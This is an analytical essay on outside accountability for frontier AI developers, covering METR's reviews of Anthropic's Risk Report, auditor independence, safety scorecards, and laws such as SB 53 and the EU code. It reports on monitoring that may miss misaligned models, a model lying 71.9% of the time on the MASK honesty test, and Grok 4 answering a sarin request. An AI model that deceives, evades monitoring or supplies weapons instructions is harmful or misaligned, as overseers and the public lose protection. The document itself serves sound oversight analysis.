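Suppose Anthropic's two executives approve a Risk Report on day 0, and the company publishes it and sends it to the board and the LTBT the same day. Anthropic then has a week to give the report to the reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it, so their comments could arrive on day 37.

A Risk Report covers models that Anthropic has already deployed by a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. When the report is published, people will therefore have been using the models for some time.

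| Step | Latest date under these assumptions | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Date on which the report's coverage ends | Day −30 | July 15 |
| Anthropic publishes the report | Day 0 | August 14 |
| Reviewers receive it | Day 7 | Not disclosed |
| Reviewers publish their comments | Day 37 | October 20 (day 67) and November 5 (day 83) |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the August report to the 14th, so METR's first review of it came 67 days later. By then, the models the report covered had been in use for at least 97 days. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone missed a deadline, because the 30-day timeline is a request and may not have applied to this review, and METR may have received the report late.

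A late review can still be useful. Anthropic can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, or use the criticism when it decides about the next one. Executives who expect an outsider to publish a critique may also be more careful. But none of this helps much if the harm occurs in the first few weeks, as it could with a model that is good at hacking.

Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may make this a requirement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent for starting early. It drew on drafts, so reviewers could begin while the company's experts were still writing.

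### METR's review of October 2026

In the August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they saw nothing beyond the confidential version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Its comments on a draft led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

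Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The first of the eight main claims in Anthropic's case is that its models probably don't have strong "covert capabilities". If a future model does have them, the company will have to rely much more on its other claims, such as that hidden bad intentions are very unlikely and that monitoring would probably prevent serious harm. Capabilities might also change suddenly as models grow, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument.

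Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. To see why this is such a serious criticism, suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes the company's checks. If the checks catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance that this one is dangerous to

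(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%.

If the checks catch only 30%, the chance after a pass is still about 7%. The company would report the same result in both cases, so a reader who didn't know how sensitive the checks were could not tell which case applied.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version but included in the confidential one also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that external review can add something, because even an expert who read the public report carefully would have come away with too favourable an impression.

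Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required the review. The company had not concluded that any of its models was highly capable, so the first condition did not hold. Anthropic could also veto the review, which doesn't fit the policy's rules for formal reviews. The LTBT could have asked for it, but there is no public evidence that it did. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for allowing criticism that it could have avoided or suppressed.

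The review records no reply from Anthropic beyond the comments on the draft. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto under these terms. It can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and the design of its models, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. The new access is a good answer to the complaint that METR saw only a report, but it does not make the monitoring any stronger.

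### A factor of two

On November 5, METR published another review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

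Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But most readers would probably have imagined a figure of about 1.5. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of progress is part of the test for whether a model is highly capable, and that classification makes a review compulsory.

METR made its own estimate in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although Bot Mutiny notes that METR would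 not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish only its overall conclusions, the remaining evidence and a table of the kinds of information it had seen but could not discuss.

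Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject matter, since the details of how a company makes better models are among its most valuable secrets. If so, outside reviewers will be able to show the public least about the trend that Anthropic's policy treats as most dangerous.

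Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the November study partway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that it was hiding a bad answer. Still, a company that can withdraw questions has considerable control over what the auditor finds. The dropped check could verify commitments like OpenAI's apparently broken promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

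### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

An auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to please it. The best experimental evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting plants to get a yearly report from a private auditor whom the plant chose and paid.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, leaving the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

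- The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team measured the pollution again at a random sample of the plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The researchers had the pollution measured independently and found that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

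Emissions from the plants under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average change that came mostly from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the problem was not simply that Gujarat had dishonest auditors.

This is strong evidence because the plants were assigned at random and the researchers measured real emissions. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the first three were introduced together. The plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, which AI companies mostly do not.

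Some of the evidence from Gujarat applies to AI. The auditors there misreported a quantity that anyone with the right instrument could measure again. An AI auditor could more easily shade a judgement such as "the risk is low", because nobody could prove it wrong. A second check would be less useful for the same reason, but another team could still repeat parts of the work, such as recounting the answers to a survey or rereading a random tenth of the transcripts.

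Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy. It works when there are dozens of competent auditors, but only a handful of organisations may be able to assess a risk argument about the most capable models.

#### Is METR independent?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, only free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR needs access to companies to do its work, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team also discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

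SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". A financial auditor who had lived with or dated people at the client would normally have to withdraw.

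Anthropic's rules for formal reviews would exclude some of these ties. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. But the rules don't mention friends, former partners or job offers. A reviewer also should not be a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but this would permit a team that gets 90% of its income from them.

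METR's record partly counters the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It criticised the evidence in two Anthropic reports this year and said publicly that the company had redacted most of what mattered in a third study, though it agreed with Anthropic in its May, October and November reviews that the risk was low. It may well have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow, if METR thought a popular model was too dangerous to keep on sale.

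SE Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic could end the embedded team's access by taking back its laptops.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has less reason than METR to fear losing its place in AI safety research, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and that financial or operational dependence is also a problem.

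The LTBT has to approve formal reviewers, but the company still draws up the list of candidates. Letting the trustees choose the reviewers, and paying the reviewers from a fund that several developers contribute to, would come closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat and would not require a new law.

### How much assurance does an audit give?

Readers usually can't tell a two-day test from a six-month investigation if a company describes both as "independent evaluation". Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and more than 30 colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how far to rely on an audit's findings.

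They define an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. An audit would therefore include all three jobs described above and cover the organisation as well as its models.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit. Fortune (2026) compares it to the limited-access outside testing that AI companies already use. Level 4 is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The Decoder reports that the paper calls this level "treaty-grade", meaning roughly that rival governments could rely on it. According to the summary in Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, the paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

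METR's October review would presumably rank near the bottom of such a scale. The reviewers could find flaws in Anthropic's reasoning, but they would have had little way to tell if the report had misdescribed the company's monitoring. An embedded team can compare the report with the monitoring system. An embedded team's review would still fall well short of Level 4, because the team would be using tools that Anthropic supplies and could withdraw.

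Labels like these would make it harder for a company to oversell a superficial check. But a company could also use them to mislead people, by advertising that it had undergone a Level 2 audit without mentioning that it had done badly. The auditor should therefore publish the level and the findings together.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other researchers would then have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement.

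She adds that publication would help people judge the evaluators. If a reviewer announces only that the risk is low, it is very hard to tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one.

Cotra is persuasive about claims such as "unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely", but many of a company's claims are much more ordinary. Checking whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters were on for a given group of contractors required no advance in the science of risk, so an auditor could have done it in 2025. Delaying such audits until researchers agree about the harder questions would be a mistake. Standards for auditors could require a definite answer about whether staff followed a procedure, and a full account of the evidence behind any opinion about risk.

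### Secrecy, security and a shortage of reviewers

One of companies' three main reasons for limiting outside scrutiny is that safety evidence can contain trade secrets or help criminals. This is often true, and Anthropic says it is why it gives evaluators deep access and lets them share their conclusions, instead of publishing everything. But the need for secrecy justifies limiting what auditors publish more than it justifies limiting what they see. Companies can also use it as an excuse to withhold embarrassing facts, which may be in the same paragraph as valuable ones. Using that excuse is riskier when auditors can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

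A more practical objection is that each outsider with a company laptop gives spies another person to bribe or hack, and a stolen model could do far more harm than a missed audit finding. But most audits don't require a copy of the model's weights. An auditor can check when staff finished a test, or whether a filter was on, using records that are much less dangerous to lose. Six researchers also add little risk at a company that already shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.

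The shortage of qualified people is harder to dispute. Fortune identified it as an obstacle when AVERI launched. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by then and was seeking $13 million to support 14 staff. METR could spare only about two and a half people for its November study. Under the Accord, six companies are supposed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so several may soon be competing for the same few experts. The companies are also competing to employ these experts themselves, as the job offer to METR's researcher illustrates.

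Some of this work does not need specialists, though. Ordinary accounting and cybersecurity firms could check the test dates and access records, which would give the few people who can judge whether a model might be hiding its abilities more time to do so.

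## Do public scorecards and campaigns change what companies do?

METR's researchers can ask Anthropic for internal records, but almost nobody else can. Journalists, academics and campaign groups mostly have to judge companies by what anyone can read or try. They compare a safety framework with its previous version, track deadlines, publish grades, test new models, and complain to the press or to regulators. This work is cheap and doesn't need a company's permission. Its effects are hard to measure, because companies seldom credit their critics and new laws have encouraged the same changes.

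### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, has published the most detailed grades. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. A practice that a company never mentions gets 0%, and "we may consider" gets less than "we will". Anthropic came top with 34% and OpenAI got 33%, while Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. (Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.)

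The marks are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies already know how to set up a risk committee, so the gap in governance looks more like a choice than a technical problem.

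Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 got 25% each for roughly similar roles. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under its ordinary internal audit.

Some of the best commitments come from companies that are not known for the most powerful models. G42 scored 90% for a risk committee of managers, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for giving its board or a risk committee the final decision. Perhaps the leading developers should copy them, although these commitments may be firm because the companies don't expect to need them. A company can easily promise to hold back a dangerous model if it is unlikely to build one soon.

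### Comparing one edition with the next

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. In its February 2025 edition, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that could review its decisions. In the next edition, that September, it referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, dropping the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace and requiring only that progress accelerate substantially from "historical rates".

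xAI's changes were mostly to its verbs. In a February 2025 draft, it committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In the final version six months later, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of what it publishes.

Neither company clearly justified these changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its practices while simplifying its documents, so the comparison doesn't prove that either became less careful. But outsiders now have less to hold them to. For example, they can't check whether the right council approved a model if the company no longer says which council is responsible.

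### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. Its Summer 2026 Index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence collected up to June 3. The indicators include safety benchmark results and reports of serious incidents, so the grades reflect some of the companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators.

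Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The table compares the grades most relevant to accountability with SaferAI's scores and the results of Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments.

| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: governance | Index: safety framework | Index: governance | White House commitments |
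|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | B | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | Not scored | D- | D- | Not scored |
| Z.ai | Not scored | Not scored | D- | F | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | F | F | Not scored |
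| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | F | F | Not scored |

xAI beats Google DeepMind on governance in SaferAI's scores but does much worse in the Index. This is less contradictory than it looks, because the two organisations use the word differently. SaferAI looks for risk officers, committees and audits in the text of a framework. Three of the Index's four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about the company's legal structure. Anthropic's B is therefore not a verdict on how it decides whether to release a model.

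Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Suppose four experts graded one of the six areas. If one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the average for that area would have been 0.25 higher and the overall score about 0.04 higher, enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

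### Grading what companies disclose

Wang and colleagues measured only whether a company had published evidence of keeping each White House commitment. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and initially agreed on 76% of the scores. Many of their disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments.

Some of the high scores are misleading. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Google scored 77%, but within three months of the study's cut-off at the end of 2024 it had released a major model without a safety report.

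The study can't show whether making the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. But all of them had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better.

### Do companies respond to their grades?

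Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They cite general work on corporate reputation and a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers, which was presumably included by mistake.

Research on an older scorecard is more relevant. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecoms companies on how they treat users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen that used the group's internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the scores were useful to social movements because they were clear and newsworthy. Scorecards may therefore work mainly by giving campaigners material they can use.

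At least one AI company has done roughly what a grader asked. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. That December, Anthropic published the part covering breaches of its RSP. The institute can't take all the credit, because the AI Whistleblower Initiative had been asking for the same thing and SB 53's whistleblowing rules were about to take effect.

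Mistral is a counterexample. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks companies' promises, listed it among the signatories that had not fully kept their Seoul summit commitments. Seventeen months later, Mistral came last in the Index and had still not published a safety framework. Public criticism probably has more effect on a company like Anthropic, which attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for safety.

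Grades also haven't stopped the leading companies from weakening their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the Index's finding that major developers had weakened key commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, its three highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, as had Meta.

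### xAI's overdue framework

xAI published its draft framework on February 10, 2025, and promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed when the deadline passed, and the press picked up the story, including Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI still did not publish the framework.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, in July without a system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety evaluations but said they at least did some testing and documented it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had done some tests for dangerous capabilities.

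xAI finally published a framework and a model card for Grok 4 on August 20, 102 days after its deadline. The draft had included example thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which were missing from the final version. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. (The draft was unclear about whether those limits applied before or after safeguards.)

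The new framework set one definite limit. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed this out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

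xAI's model card offered two reasons not to worry. The model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas, and the company did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. Both may be true, but xAI had not included an exception for either in its limit. There was no direct reply to the criticism when AI Lab Watch reposted the article a week later. The Information then reported the breach, just as California's governor signed SB 53.

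Stein-Perlman could prove this breach because xAI had committed to a specific number. He also thought the number was nearly worthless, since a model that lies on request isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals, and a dangerous model could behave well on the test. Outsiders could therefore show that xAI had broken its commitment, but not that the breach had put anyone in more danger.

His own testing came closer to measuring danger. A week after xAI announced new safeguards, Grok 4 still answered a request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin, but it refused by the time he published. That is a real change in the product, though it's unclear whether criticism contributed to it.

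On December 30, xAI (2025) updated its framework again and stated that it complied with SB 53, which took effect two days later. The company had missed its voluntary deadline by more than three months despite public criticism, but it published this update before the legal deadline. One case can't prove that the law made the difference, but it is consistent with xAI caring more about penalties than about bad publicity.

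### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. A spokesperson told journalists on April 2 that one was "forthcoming", and Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it still hadn't appeared. Google had promised the White House and the governments at the Seoul summit that it would be open about the safety of its models. Google described this version as experimental, although the public could already use it.

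Google published a short model card on April 16 and a longer technical report at the end of the month. The press coverage may have led Google to publish sooner, but the company had said it would publish something anyway.

In August, 60 UK legislators signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the model's release in March, too late to affect the decision to release it.

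By the time of the letter, the late report had been public for four months, so the campaigners could hope to influence only the next release. Google published a model card the same day it released Gemini 3 Pro in November, as they had wanted. But the European Union had introduced its own documentation requirements by then, so the letter was not Google's only reason to publish on time.

### Complaints with the law behind them

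In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as High risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI and the Safety Advisory Group judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on indirect tests.

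The Midas Project deserves credit for getting OpenAI to explain how it reads its own rule. But it couldn't settle who was right, because OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests. Only a regulator or a court could have overruled the company, and there is no public sign that California took up this complaint. (The possible fines are a separate subject.)

Campaigners had much more success with OpenAI's restructuring. In late 2024, the company announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal and policy advocates, published an open letter in April 2025 asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

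This is the clearest effect of any campaign here, because the company changed a major decision and cited outside pressure as the reason. The attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit and could have challenged the plan in court. Campaigners made sure the attorneys general knew about the problem and gave them arguments, but a similar letter sent only to OpenAI would probably have achieved much less.

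### Can the graders be trusted?

The organizations that grade companies have their own aims. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns against building superintelligence. The Index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably object that these two indicators measure agreement and cooperation with the institute more than safety.

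SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, then gave it the third-highest score of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42. The Index also uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, so the fact that both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest means less than it seems to.

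A bigger problem is that a company could raise its score by rewriting its documents, without changing what it does. xAI got 75% from SaferAI for its promises to disclose risks, even though it had released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI got 0% for internal audit because its framework doesn't mention any, but the company has since advertised for auditors who would examine how it governs its models. SaferAI deliberately graded only the documents, so these scores are not errors.

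Grades for conduct would be harder to game. A watchdog could list every promise that has a date or a number and record whether the company kept it. The Midas Project did a simple version of this when it tracked the Seoul deadline. Such a list would leave out most of the important questions about safety, but companies would find it hard to dispute.

That kind of tracking gives companies a reason to promise less. A watchdog can catch xAI breaking its limit on dishonesty, but Mistral never set such a limit. Scorecards partly correct for this by giving companies a zero or an F for saying nothing. But if a company minds a bad grade less than a headline about a broken promise, its safest choice is to publish something vague. SB 53 prevents the largest developers from staying silent altogether, but it doesn't force them to be specific.

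### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. They included the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and Encode, a youth-led group that had supported SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill, which had little obvious connection to Musk's case.

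Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. That was a fair question to ask about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Musk also runs a competitor, xAI, and has given money to the Future of Life Institute. But Encode and The Midas Project both said that he did not fund them, and the institute did not favour xAI, which it gave an F. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great".

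Answering a subpoena can take up much of a small group's time and money, though a large company can do it without much trouble. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Johnston still accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later. The subpoena may have discouraged other small groups from complaining, but nobody can count the complaints they decided not to make.

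## What happens when a company breaks its own policy?

In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the relevant rule was ambiguous, and nobody with authority over the company settled the question. Most disputes about safety frameworks have ended this way. A company that broke its own policy used to risk bad publicity, resignations and lost customers, but not a fine. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to documents that companies once wrote voluntarily, and New York will do so in January 2027.

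### California makes companies follow their own text

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out. The bill does not set a safety standard, so the company decides what to promise under each heading, but breaking a promise is a violation. If a framework promises outside testers two weeks with every new model and the company gives them two days, the state can fine the company, even though no law requires two weeks.

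A company can also violate SB 53 by failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report a serious incident, or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. A false statement is exempt if it was made reasonably and in good faith. The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

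Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog like The Midas Project can complain but can't take the company to court under SB 53. The public will also see little of the incident reports, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, which might show how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

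The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. It was $10 million until late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law leaves open how to count violations, so a company that released a model without four required tests might have committed one violation or four. Even a $4 million fine would be small for a leading developer. The penalty section provides only for fines, not for a court order to withdraw the model.

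California appears to have imposed no public penalties under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That could mean that companies have mostly followed their frameworks, that the state has settled matters quietly, or that it has trouble detecting breaches.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Breaking the code is therefore not an offence in itself, but a signatory that breaks it loses its easiest way to prove that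 it is obeying the law.

The code goes further than SB 53 on who should be responsible. Signatories commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility, and the code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume is good enough.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it | What OpenAI's public framework discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited |
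| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | The Irish company, but no executive |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the people who own the risks | An executive who does *not* run research or products | Legal and compliance reviews, but no executive |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Not disclosed |

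This is close to the three lines model from other industries, with the board added. Its most useful feature is the rule that the executive who monitors risk should not also run the work that creates it. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is still its chief science officer, and Anthropic gave him the monitoring role for European purposes, the company would fall outside the presumption, though it could still argue that the arrangement works. Anthropic may also have given the role to somebody else.

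The gaps in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the document it keeps for the EU, so regulators may have a list of names that the public does not.

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, that would be $900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A fine that large could make it rational for a company to keep a promise even if it were fairly unlikely to be caught breaking it. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any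 developer under these powers, which is unsurprising after four months.

### New York's narrower law

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have enforced that ban even against a company that fully followed its own framework, if the framework was bad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban.

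The amended law is stricter than California's in a few places. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

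| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | RAISE Act as amended | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Publish and follow a framework | Assess and reduce systemic risk; the code is one way to show it | Publish and follow a framework | Set up four layers of control |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Who can impose it | A court, if the attorney general sues | European Commission | A court, if the attorney general sues | Nobody |
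| Start | January 1, 2026 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| Known penalties | None | None | Not yet in force | Not applicable |

### The White House Accord

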